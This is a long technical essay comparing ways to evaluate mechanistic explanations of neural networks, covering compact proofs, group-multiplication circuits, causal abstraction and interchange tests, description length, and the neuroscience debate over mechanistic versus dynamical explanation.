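*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) compares two earlier explanations of these networks. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found that each neuron's lists are weighted sums of the entries of matrices that form a representation of the group. In a representation, multiplying the matrices for x and y gives the matrix for their product xy (y first, then x). Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network turns x and y into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the result with each answer z by computing the trace, or diagonal sum, of the matrix for xy followed by the inverse of z. The trace is largest when z is right. In the simplest representation, whose matrices contain only zeros and ones, the trace counts the objects that stay in place, so it is 5 for the right answer and at most 3 for any other.

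Stander and colleagues (2024) explained the same networks with cosets, which are shifted copies of a subgroup. For example, the 24 permutations that move the second object to position 4 form a coset. In this account, each neuron has its own coset. The neuron's l(x) and r(y) cancel when the product is in the coset, and its u(z) is lower for answers in the coset than for answers outside it. An active neuron therefore favours answers outside its coset.

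In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call the two mechanisms inconsistent with each other and use them to show that the field has no agreed criteria for choosing between explanations.

Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with interventions. Exchanging the l and r lists ruined the network's accuracy, as did reversing the sign of one list, but reversing the signs of both did no harm. These results don't establish that a network uses cosets, since Wu and colleagues got the same pattern from networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group has no subgroups except itself and the one containing only zero, so the coset account can't apply. Exchanging the lists left accuracy at 4%, compared with 1% in the original experiment.

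### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter test. It works like this:

1. Use the explanation to write a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number.
2. Prove that this number can never exceed the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are and even if the explanation is wrong.
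3. Run the program on the trained network. The argument from step 2 and the record of the run together prove that the accuracy is at least that number.
4. Score the explanation by how close the number is to the true accuracy and by how much computation the run took, which stands in for the length of the proof.

Two programs give a valid lower bound without using any explanation of the network. One always returns 0, and the other runs the network on every possible input. A useful explanation should give a bound well above 0 with much less computation than the second program.

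The program has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, so errors can't cancel as they can under causal scrubbing.

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 one-layer transformers with a single attention head. Each reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give the next smaller number, and it copies what it attends to.

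Checking all 64^4 lists, nearly 17 million, takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations. A shorter proof relies only on how the network's parts are connected. It checks lists that contain the maximum, the last number and at most one other number. For 5, 9, 2, 7, these simpler lists include 5, 9, 5, 7 and 2, 9, 2, 7. If the network is right on all the simpler versions of a list, it must be right on the list itself. Even shorter proofs can treat many small numbers together because attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.

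Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding a proof uses by counting its unexplained dimensions, which are the free numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the structure the proof assumes is correct. The proof that runs the network on every list has 2^30 unexplained dimensions, because there are 64^4 lists and each has 64 scores.

| Proof | Average proven accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
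|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 99.92% | 2^47 | 2^30 |
| Check only the simpler lists | 95.3% | 2^25 | 2^14 |
| Also treat small numbers together | 70.2% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Also reduce attention to its main pattern | 67.5% | 2^22 | 2^12 |
| Use the crudest estimates for attention and for the path around it | 28.3% | 2^21 | 2^13 |

Across the 102 kinds of proof tested, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Most of this trend in the table comes from the first three rows. In later rows, simplifying further weakens the bound without a visible saving.

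The score has two parts, the accuracy proved and the number of operations the proof takes, and it doesn't specify how to weigh them against each other. Without a decision about that, an explanation that proves 95% accuracy in 2^25 operations can't be ranked against one that proves 70% in 2^21. Overall, proofs that used more understanding had worse bounds, because they compressed the network more and lost more detail. Among proofs of the same type, the bound was tighter for networks that fitted the explanation better, although fit accounted for only 41% of the variation even for the type with the clearest trend.

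The advantage over running every input grows quickly with list length. For lists of 20 numbers, exhaustive checking would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times the compute used to train GPT-3. The proof based on simpler lists guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. A random sample would estimate the accuracy more closely, but it couldn't rule out a cluster of failures outside the sample.

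### What the proofs found in the group networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks to multiply permutations of five objects and tried to prove a lower bound on their accuracy from the coset account, but the bound was 0% every time. The matrix account doesn't explain how the neurons' max operation multiplies matrices. They give no separate figure for it, but they report that neither of these earlier accounts was enough for a useful bound.

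Wu and colleagues then looked for structure missing from both accounts. For permutations of four objects, one of the representations is the set of rotations and reflections of a tetrahedron, each of which takes every corner to a corner. They call such a set of points a ρ-set, where ρ is the representation. They found that the network has a neuron, or several that act as one, for each ordered pair of points in the set.

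A version for three objects is small enough to work out by hand. The three positions have the values 0, 1 and 2. The neuron for the pair (j, i) takes the value of the position that x sends to i and subtracts the value of the position to which y sends j. Its activity is the result, or zero if the result is negative, and it lowers the score of every answer that sends j to i by this amount. If the right answer sends j to i, the two positions are the same and the neuron is inactive, so no neuron ever lowers the right answer's score.

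With x = 213 and y = 132, the neuron for the pair (1, 3) has activity 2 − 0 = 2, so 312 and 321 each lose 2. After all nine neurons have acted, the scores are:

| Answer | 231 | 132 | 213 | 123 | 312 | 321 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

For any other x and y, the same six scores appear on different answers. The right answer always scores 1 more than the runner-up, so checking one pair is enough to check them all. To use this symmetry, the proof's program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and finds its margin from a single pair. It then calculates, for every pair, the most that the trained network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this difference, the trained network must be right.

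The new account includes what both earlier teams observed. In the example, the coset of the neuron for (1, 3) is the set of permutations that send 1 to 3, and the neuron's lists are also weighted sums of matrix entries. Wu and colleagues prove that a list has both properties only if it comes from a ρ-set. The observations about single neurons were therefore compatible, but an account of how the neurons work together was missing.

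Two of the representations for five objects have 4 × 4 matrices, but networks learn one of them much more often. The account also explains this difference, which no accuracy bound measures. The more common one's smallest ρ-set has 5 points and needs 25 neurons, while the other's has 10 points and needs 100.

For 45 of the 100 networks, the new proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. For roughly half, it guaranteed nothing. Many of the failures had a visible cause, either that different neurons used different position values or that some pairs had no neuron. These faults affected 45% of the networks, and the average bound for the rest was 91.7%. The average for all 100 was 50.4%, almost exactly 55% of 91.7%, so the faulty networks contributed practically nothing to it. All 100 networks had an actual accuracy of about 100%, so accuracy alone could not have separated those that fit the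 explanation from those that didn't.

Checking with the explanation took 0.75 seconds, only about three times as fast as the 2.20 seconds for exhaustive checking, although in theory exhaustive checking takes 120 times as many steps here, up to a constant factor. The 0.75 seconds also excludes the search for the explanation, which the researchers ran several times for each network, keeping the version with the best bound. Choosing the best is harmless because every bound is valid. The same approach gave no meaningful bound on the networks' loss, which also depends on the confidence of their predictions.

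Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an empty bound is weak evidence against an explanation, because whoever translates the explanation into a program may make needlessly pessimistic choices. The proofs rank the ρ-set account first, but they don't show whether the matrix or the coset account came closer, because both scored zero.

### Counting bits instead of steps

Description length could separate them. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a version for explanations made of parts, which they call compositional description length:

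total = bits for the wiring diagram + bits for each part + bits for translating the parts into human terms.

They require each explained part to match the network within a chosen tolerance, rather than adding a penalty for errors. In their example, a classifier turns 64 input features into four scores, two for the kind of animal and two for its colour. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each box or wire in the diagram takes 16. As a single block, the classifier takes 3 × 16 + 256 × 8 = 2,096 bits. Splitting it into three parts reduces this to 1,824, and removing an unnecessary connection between the animal and colour parts reduces it to 1,744. They don't calculate how much translation adds, which depends on the reader.

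We can count the same 8 bits per number in an ideal ρ-set circuit that has 25 neurons for five objects. All the accounts fit this circuit exactly, but they differ in how many bits they leave unspecified.

| Account | Numbers to specify | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| None: list every weight | 25 × 3 × 120 = 9,000 | 72,000 |
| Matrices: 16 coefficients per list | 25 × 3 × 16 = 1,200 | 9,600 |
| Cosets: 5 values each for l and r, 2 for u | 25 × 12 = 300 | 2,400 |
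| ρ-set: 4 independent position values and an output scale | 5 | 40 |

The count leaves out the wiring, the translation and the description of the group, which would matter most for the last row. It still ranks cosets ahead of matrices, where the proofs gave no ranking, but only for an ideal circuit. In a trained network, the weights deviate from the pattern. The bit count stays the same until the error exceeds the tolerance, whereas a proof has to show that the deviations don't change the answers. ARC's surprise accounting differs from both because it counts whatever behaviour the explanation leaves surprising.

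Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three other ways to measure simplicity: the number of things an explanation assumes, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that produces it. These measures can rank explanations differently, and a short explanation may still take a long time to check.

### What a proof about a recurrent network would need

Gross and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both studied networks without recurrence. Even in this setting, Gross and colleagues' bound became useless when they simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, because the small errors in each matrix gave the product of the matrices a worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the real one. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so a proof about it has to deal with this problem repeatedly.

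Suppose an idealised version of the network is wrong by at most 0.001 at each step, and each step multiplies any existing error by at most L. The guaranteed limit on the total error is then:

| L | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.016 | 138 | about 10^39 |

The limit stops growing only if L is below 1, and stable fixed points can satisfy this condition. For the three-bit flip-flop, one could draw a region around each of the eight stable points and prove that every state in the region stays there after a step without input. These eight checks would cover delays of any length. One would also have to prove that each combination of pulses takes the state to the right region, assuming the pulses are far enough apart for the network to settle.

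Eigenvalues below 1 aren't quite enough for this. The two-neuron example from the copying network has eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.6, but its one-way coupling means a single step can lengthen an error by 8%. If we measure distance so that d counts five times as much as s, a step multiplies an error by at most 0.91, and the proof works. A dynamical explanation that included the coupling would show which distance to use.

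A slow manifold helps less, because errors along it persist. L is therefore about 1, and the limit grows with every step, as the drift bound does. Fixed points on the manifold can stop this growth, because a state that drifts smoothly around a ring can't pass a fixed point without noise or new input. A proof for a trained network would have to locate these points and show from the weights that the ring attracts nearby states, and Fenichel's theorem doesn't give the numbers needed for this.

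ARC's analysis of its 10-parameter recurrent network derives an error rate from the weights, but the network runs for only two steps, so errors have little time to build up.

In a recurrent network that multiplied a long sequence of random permutations, a guarantee covering 95% of pairs would lose up to five percentage points per step and guarantee nothing after 20 steps. A guarantee covering every pair would hold for a sequence of any length, provided each step also brought the hidden state close enough to the correct one of 120 stored states for the next multiplication to work.

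## Whether one test can score both kinds of explanation

A recurrent network that multiplies permutations of five objects has to keep 120 groups of hidden states distinct, one for each permutation, and each input has to move it from the current group to the correct next one. This explanation describes the network as a much smaller machine, with 120 states and a multiplication table, whose state matches the network's current group after every input. Causal abstraction provides a way to test that match, and it is the strongest candidate for scoring both circuit and dynamical explanations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a common foundation for many methods, including activation patching, ablation and causal scrubbing.

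An explanation in this sense has two parts: a simpler model G, and a map m from the network's states to the simpler model's states. If F is the network's update, h its hidden state and x the input, the explanation holds when

m(F(h, x)) = G(m(h), x).

On the left, the network updates and we map the result. On the right, we map first and then update the simpler model. The two sides must also agree after an intervention that sets part of the network to a new value and makes the matching change in G.

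| Explanation | What m does | What G is |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Matches each variable to a group of neurons or a direction | A wiring diagram, with a function for each variable |
| Finite automaton | Gives every state in a region the same label | A table of which label follows which, for each input |
| Reduced flow | Gives the position along a slow manifold | An equation for how that position changes |

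The standard account of the three-bit flip-flop is an automaton with eight states. It fails during a flip, while the network is still moving from one stable point to the next, so a test must let the network settle before comparing it with the automaton.

Geiger and colleagues also give an example that ends in an equilibrium. Bubble sort passes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours in the wrong order, so 3, 2, 1 becomes 2, 1, 3, then 1, 2, 3, and stops changing. They start from a model with a variable for every comparison, drop the comparisons, merge the values each position takes over time, and keep only the value it settles on. The final model gives the sorted list but not the number of passes. A list of a network's stable points leaves out the same kind of information.

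### The two-unit memory as a single variable

For the two-unit memory, let m = x1 − x2, and let G be one variable that never changes without input. As long as neither activity exceeds 1,

dm/dt = (1 − x1 − x2) − (1 − x1 − x2) = 0,

so this account is exact, both on the line of fixed points and off it.

Now push unit 2 up by 1 from the middle of the line, which takes the state to (0.5, 1.5). The inhibition of unit 1 exceeds its drive, so the max sets its input to zero:

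dx1/dt = −0.5 + 0 = −0.5
dx2/dt = −1.5 + 0.5 = −1
dm/dt = −0.5 + 1 = 0.5.

According to the one-variable account, m stays at −1. In the network, m rises to −0.82 within one unit of time and then stops. By then x2 has fallen back to 1. No other equation in m alone would work, because the state (0, 1) also has m = −1 but doesn't move.

The account is therefore complete for states in the unit square and incomplete beyond it. Someone who started from the middle of the line and pushed one unit by at most 0.5 would never discover that it is incomplete. A claim of completeness needs to specify a range of states, and the test has to cover that range.

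An explanation with fewer variables also faces fewer tests, because Geiger and colleagues test only interventions that have a counterpart in G. If we cut the connection from unit 2 to unit 1, dm/dt becomes x2, which m doesn't determine. But a G with one variable has no connection to cut, so their test leaves this intervention out.

### Swapping values between runs

In a larger network nobody can try every state, so researchers use states that the network reaches on real inputs. An interchange intervention is activation patching in which researchers use a hypothesis to predict the resulting output. The Stanford AI Lab illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores their sum in a particular neuron, and then adds the third. The intermediate sum is 4 for the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 9 for the inputs 4, 5, 6. If the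 9 replaces the 4 in the first run, the output should be 9 + 5 = 14 under this hypothesis. The researcher then copies the neuron's activity from the second run into the first and checks whether the network outputs 14.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and G give the same output. (Unlike the swaps in causal scrubbing, these may change the answer.)

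Geiger and colleagues use a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which gives 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose one input for the main run and two more whose intermediate results replace its own. A network they built by hand agrees with the algorithm on all of them. The neurons in a trained network don't divide as neatly into groups, so a method called distributed alignment search learns a rotation of the hidden state under which these swaps work.

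Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that this accuracy doesn't directly measure whether the internal states match. They propose checking m against G after each step and after every longer stretch from the start, because small errors can build up. They also replace parts of the network with the matching parts of G and check the output.

The two-unit memory with an inhibition of 0.99 shows why both checks are needed. Suppose the explanation is that the network stores D, the difference between its units, rounded to the nearest 0.1, and never changes it. If D's starting value is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the rounded value is the same after one unit of time in 95% of cases, but after 100 units of time in only about 6%. If the network's output were only the sign of D, interchange accuracy would still be 100% at both delays.

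### When the map does the work

A different map rescues the one-variable account without any change to G. For states with x2 above 1 and x1 between 0 and 1, let

m = x1·e^(−(x2 − 1)/x1) − 1.

This is the difference the state will eventually settle on. From (0.5, 1.5) it is −0.82 and stays constant as the state moves, so dm/dt = 0 again.

The rescue is arguably an improvement here because the formula is so short, but the same trick works for any network that settles down. If m labels each state with where it will end up, the label never changes. G is then trivially correct, and any forecast has to come from m.

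Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general version of this objection. If m may be arbitrarily complex, then any algorithm that solves a task passes the interchange test on any network that solves it, given a few conditions:

- one could list the possible inputs, as one could list all texts;
- no two inputs lead to the same hidden state in any layer;
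- in every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that produces it;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The conditions suggest why a map can match the algorithm however the network gets its answers. Each hidden state identifies its input, so the map can assign it the values the algorithm would have computed from that input. Each answer also has a hidden state that produces it, so the map can send every swap to a state that gives the answer the algorithm requires.

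Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps. On the task with two pairs, now using vectors instead of shapes, linear maps were clearly less accurate in the third layer than in earlier ones, which one might take as evidence about where the network computes each comparison. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached over 80% even on an untrained network. On the name task, the maps reached 100% on untrained language models. The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, since they can't do the task, so in this respect the problem looks worse in the experiments than in the theorem. One algorithm stayed near 50% with every map, which the researchers attribute to the maps still being too simple.

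However, the learned maps had low accuracy when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. They had apparently memorised facts about particular names, and testing on new names is an easy way to detect this. A researcher can also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network and report both scores.

The more common remedy is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend this if there is reason to think the network stores the relevant quantities linearly. Otherwise they see no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. They found that the success of linear maps followed the 410-million-parameter model's improvement during training fairly closely. But even linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so they too may learn part of the answer.

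Linear maps also suit some explanations better than others. In Sussillo and Barak's one-bit system, a push of 1.36 crosses the curved boundary between the two memories but not the straight line that approximates it. The two-label automaton describes this network correctly, but a test restricted to linear maps would mark it wrong for that push. Circuits whose variables are neurons or directions don't have this problem. The restriction to linear maps, though meant to make the test rigorous, can therefore bias it against dynamical explanations.

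### Many explanations of one tiny network

Even with simple maps, more than one explanation can pass the test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One can compute XOR as "either, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network was small enough for the researchers to list and test all its possible circuits.

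They found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly when run alone. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. When they started from algorithms instead, they tried only two and found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect interchange accuracy. Both algorithms had matches.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

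The test behind the circuit counts is easy to pass, because a circuit only has to work on its own. The completeness test from *Interpretability in the Wild*, which removes the same components from the circuit and the whole model, would probably eliminate many of the 85 circuits. This argument is weaker for the 159 matches, which passed every swap.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. One is to stop expecting a unique explanation and accept any that can be used to predict and control the network. Another is to require an explanation to cover all of the network's states, with a reason for anything it omits. A third is to require success on several kinds of test, though the tests may give conflicting results. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different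 algorithm.

### Why faithfulness scores disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, study explanations that point to the parts of an input behind a decision. Two of their criteria are easy to compare on an invented film review containing the words "superb", "excellent" and "recommended". Suppose a classifier scores the full review 0.9 for positivity, and "excellent" can stand in for "superb".

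| Word named by the explanation | Score with only that word | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| recommended | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Sufficiency favours "superb", whereas comprehensiveness, which like necessity measures the loss after removal, favours "recommended". Neither has made a measurement error.

Shanklin and colleagues trace such reversals to three choices: what one takes the explanation to claim, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. They argue that the general demand for faithfulness leaves these choices open, and that they must depend on how the explanation will be used. Their main example is the notice in which American lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing someone credit.

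Their analysis doesn't cover tests that alter a model's internals, but those tests involve the same choices. Geiger and colleagues' graded version of causal abstraction doesn't specify how to measure the similarity of two states, how often each intervention occurs, or whether to report an average or some other summary. Interchange accuracy corresponds to one combination of these three choices.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two scores to compare pairs of equal-sized circuits that four automatic methods had found in language models. The first score measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the intact model's. The second, measured on new prompts, was the share of answers on which the circuit and the model agreed or, for one task, the share of valid answers. The circuit that did better on the first score did worse on the second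 in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

The score's reliability depended heavily on what replaced the excluded signals. Among edited versions of a published circuit for comparing years, the worse circuit got the better score in 4.4% of pairs when activity from other prompts replaced those signals, and in 53.4% when zeros did. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the circuit with the better score was worse by 25.5 percentage points on average. Geng and colleagues attribute these errors to the altered inputs that the remaining components receive. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 persistent cases, the ranking reversed in 96. They had selected both the cases and the signals, so this supports their explanation of those reversals but doesn't show how common that cause is.

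"Worse" here means worse on a test that also swaps in activity from other prompts. Someone who thought zeros were the right replacement could make the opposite complaint. When both tests used activity from other prompts, the average loss from choosing the wrong edited circuit was only 1 to 4 points on the four language-model tasks, though some pairs differed by much more.

### Both kinds of explanation on one network

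We can test circuit and dynamical explanations of the two-unit memory on the same interventions by using each to predict the network's final difference D.

| Intervention | Network | Mutual inhibition, no strengths given | One variable, x1 − x2 | Two units with connection strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push (0.7, 0.3) by (0.1, −0.1) | 0.6 | No number | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Push (0.5, 0.5) by (0, 1) | −0.82 | No number | −1 | −0.82 |
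| Cut the connection from unit 2 to unit 1 | 1 | Unit 1 wins | No prediction | 1 |

The predictions in the last column are always right because they come from the network's own equation, so a fair comparison also has to penalize the size of G and m, as description-length scores do. The ranking of the other two explanations depends on how many pushes and how many cuts the test includes, and on the penalty for giving no prediction.

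Langdon and Engel's eight-node model of a larger network, which judges either colour or motion, is both kinds of explanation at once. It is a circuit because it has named connections, and a reduced flow because it is a differential equation for eight quantities, so one score applies to both. Its connections closely match the larger network's, which is evidence that m and G fit together, although Langdon and Engel didn't report an interchange accuracy.

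ARC's 432-parameter network is a harder case because its two explanations are separate. ARC explains it with five neurons that track running maxima, and Keane explains it with a spiral whose angle gives the position of the second-largest number. An interchange test of Keane's account would copy the angle from one list's run into another's and check whether the answer changes to match. A test of ARC's would copy the running maximum and check the neurons that compare it with the next number. One score couldn't rank the two accounts until ARC's covered how the network turns those comparisons into one of ten positions and Keane's extended to ordinary lists.

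## Whether the two kinds of explanation answer different questions

A circuit explanation and a dynamical explanation of the same network might both be good without competing, because they answer different questions. This possibility first arose in neuroscience. According to Hu and colleagues, neuroscientists first asked what single neurons respond to, then what many neurons represent together, and then how the activity of a whole population changes over time. By about 2010, philosophers were arguing over whether an account of such changes explains anything by itself. Mechanists held that an explanation has to identify the parts that produce the behaviour, while dynamicists held that a law of motion can be enough. Both sides used a model of two moving fingers as their example.

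### Two fingers and one equation

People can wag both index fingers at a shared tempo in two steady ways. In phase, the same muscles in both hands contract together, and in antiphase they alternate. As the tempo rises, people who start in antiphase tend to slip into phase, but not the other way round. In 1985, Haken, Kelso and Bunz described this with a single variable φ, the relative phase, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0 in phase and π, or 180°, in antiphase. In the form given by Stepp, Chemero and Turvey (2011), in *Philosophy for the Rest of Cognitive Science*, φ follows

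dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ.

A small push away from 0 fades at rate a + 4b, and a small push away from π fades at rate 4b − a. The ratio b/a stands for the tempo and falls as the fingers speed up, so antiphase is stable only while b/a is above 1/4. With a = 1:

| b | Rate at which a small push fades in phase | Rate at which it fades in antiphase | Largest push that antiphase can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
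| 1 | 5 | 3 | 76° |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 60° |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 34° |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | It grows, at rate 0.2 | None |

The equation therefore predicts more than the switch. Just before the switch, the fingers should take longer and longer to recover from a disturbance. Slowing down afterwards shouldn't bring antiphase back, because moving in phase is stable at every tempo. Adding a constant δ to the right-hand side represents a difference between the two limbs. With a = b = 1 and δ = 0.5, the in-phase pattern shifts by about 6° and the antiphase pattern by about 10°.

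### The case for requiring parts

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, discuss the finger model as one of their main cases. They argue that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if it plausibly maps onto the mechanism. Its variables must correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations between components (quoted in full in Ross, 2015, *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*). The finger equation seems to fail this condition, since its variable φ isn't a muscle, a nerve or a region of the brain. If so, the equation describes what coordinated fingers do, and something else has to explain it.

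The condition is needed because a model can predict correctly and explain nothing. Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* gives the example of Ptolemy's models, which trace the planets' paths through the night sky without explaining them. Another standard example is the law that no man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant. The law is true, and it would still hold if men who have never taken the pills took them, but the pills make no difference to whether a man becomes pregnant. Similarly, someone could fit a curve to a trained network's memory error at delays of 10, 20 and 50 steps and use it to predict the error at 100. The prediction might be excellent, but the curve wouldn't show what would happen if someone cut a connection in the network.

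The condition is looser than it first appears, because Ross also quotes a separate paper in which Kaplan asks only that at least one variable correspond to at least one identifiable part, with its causal dependencies. Relative phase is a relation between two fingers, and fingers are parts of the body, so a dynamicist could claim that the equation meets the condition. A mechanist would presumably reply that the fingers' movement is what needs explaining, and that the mechanism is in the nerves and muscles that produce it. Whether the finger model meets the condition depends on what counts as part of the mechanism.

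### The case for laws of motion

*After the Philosophy of Mind* (Chemero and Silberstein, 2008) uses a different standard, counting a model as a sufficient explanation if it accurately describes what people have observed and predicts what would have happened in other circumstances. *Explanation in dynamical cognitive science* (Walmsley, 2008) argues that the finger model fits an older scheme, which explains an event by deducing it from a general law and the particular conditions. The birth control example is an objection to this position as stated.

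Chemero and Silberstein describe an experiment by Oullier and colleagues that provides a better argument. Two people sat opposite each other and moved their fingers up and down at a comfortable rate. Their movements were out of phase while their eyes were closed, spontaneously synchronised when they opened their eyes, and fell out of synchrony when they closed them again. The same kind of equation describes this coordination and the coordination between one person's two hands, even though the hands share a nervous system and the two people's fingers are linked through light, a retina and a second nervous system. The only thing researchers had to know about that link was whether the participants' eyes were open.

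Stepp and colleagues add that slightly altered forms of one equation cover handedness, learning, coordination between people, and coordination between areas of the brain. They regard this as unification, which many philosophers count as a merit of explanations. This unification partly answers the Ptolemy objection, because Ptolemy had to fit a separate set of circles to each planet. But an equation that gains a new term for every new case unifies less than it seems to, so a comparison should count the extra terms, as a description-length score does.

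Some philosophers think dynamical and mechanistic explanations are compatible. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, examined three prominent cases and concluded that some dynamical explanations are mechanistic, but describe more complex and distributed mechanisms than philosophers usually consider. Chemero and Silberstein, who are also pluralists, write that people explain the same system dynamically and mechanistically "with different questions in mind", and they see no reason to call either kind of explanation more fundamental.

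They do expect mechanistic explanation to become difficult when a system's parts have no distinct functions, or when its behaviour comes mainly from nonlinear interactions. They argue that a linear system is easier to explain because it can be split into subsystems. This helps less with a network, because the subsystems may not correspond to individual units. For example, the two-unit memory is linear in its normal range, but it splits into the sum and the difference of its units, and neither unit has a function of its own.

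### Why different neurons fire alike

Ross thinks mechanists have overlooked a type of question. One can ask why a particular neuron in a rat's brain fires as it does, and a good answer describes its parts. One can also ask why neurons with very different parts fire in the same way. The philosopher Robert Batterman drew this distinction, mainly with examples from physics.

Ross applies it to "class I" neurons, which Alan Hodgkin identified in crabs in 1948. As the current into such a neuron rises past a threshold, the neuron starts firing very slowly and then speeds up smoothly, whereas neurons of another class start abruptly at a higher frequency. Researchers have since found class I neurons in rats and in most of the mammalian cortex. The parts of these neurons vary enormously. Biologists know of over 100 molecularly distinct potassium channels, and a single neuron typically has more than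 a dozen types of channel.

To explain the shared behaviour, modellers first simplify each neuron's equations to two variables by setting the fast-changing quantities to the values they quickly approach. All the simplified models then go through the same change at the threshold. Below it, a stable and an unstable fixed point lie on a closed loop, and the state rests at the stable one. At the threshold the two points merge and disappear, so the state keeps going round the loop. In 1986, Ermentrout and Kopell proved that one can transform every model with this kind of transition into a single equation,

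dθ/dt = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)·r,

where θ is the position on the loop, r is the input measured from the threshold, and each lap is one spike. If r is positive, substituting u = tan(θ/2) gives du/dt = u² + r, so a lap takes π/√r units of time. That is 31 units at r = 0.01 and 16 at r = 0.04. Just above the threshold, the firing rate therefore grows from zero with the square root of the input, whatever channels the neuron has.

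A list of one neuron's channels can't explain this, since the next neuron has a different list. The example also counts against Kaplan and Craver's claim that a model explains better as it includes more of the relevant mechanism. Ross quotes a passage in which they argue that finding a similar pattern in other systems doesn't explain the original phenomenon and only adds more phenomena to explain. Ross answers that in this case the similarity between systems is the phenomenon to be explained.

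I think neither side gets everything it wants from this example.

The theorem shows why all neurons with this transition fire alike, but not why such different sets of channels all produce the transition, which is a question about the channels.

### Three memories that fail together

We can ask the same two questions about trained networks: why a particular network fails when we cut a particular connection, and why differently wired networks fail at the same delay.

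Different circuits can lose a stored value at the same rate, as in three small memories whose units all leak at rate 1. The first is the two-unit memory with an inhibition of 0.99. The second is a single unit that excites itself with strength 0.99. The third is a ring of three units, each exciting the next with strength 0.99, whose output is their average. In all three, the stored value shrinks at a rate of 0.01. If a memory counts as failed once its stored value has halved, each fails after ln 2/0.01, or about 69 units of time.

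| Network | Delay at which the intact network fails | Effect of cutting one connection |
|---|---|---|
| Two units that inhibit each other | 69 | The output goes to 0.99 or −0.99, depending on the connection, whatever the network had stored |
| One unit that excites itself | 69 | The output fades to 0, halving after 0.7 |
| Ring of three units that start out equal | 69 | The output fades to 0, halving after 1.6 |

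The eigenvalue of −0.01 that the three networks share explains their delay of 69, but we need the wiring to explain the effects of the cuts. With the connection strengths included, the wiring also gives the delay, but through a separate calculation for each network. These calculations don't show whether the networks have the same delay by coincidence.

Several networks sometimes fail together by coincidence. A fourth network, with an inhibition of exactly 1, doesn't drift but still loses its value to noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.06 per unit of time, the typical error reaches 0.5 after about 69 units. The first network has the same error at that point if it stored a difference of 1. Halving the noise would postpone the fourth network's failure to about 280 units but wouldn't delay the other three. So before explaining why several networks fail together, one should check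 that they respond alike to a disturbance.

The two questions call for different tests. For the cut connection, the best test is to predict the effects of cuts and weight changes, including cuts to several parts at once, because a backup can hide the effect of a single cut. For the shared delay, a better test is to measure the drift rate of a new network, not used to build the explanation, and predict when it will fail without looking at its wiring. An ablation score on one network helps little with this question. Ságodi and colleagues came close to such a test with the ring networks they trained, where the number of fixed points on the ring roughly predicted the error after very long delays.

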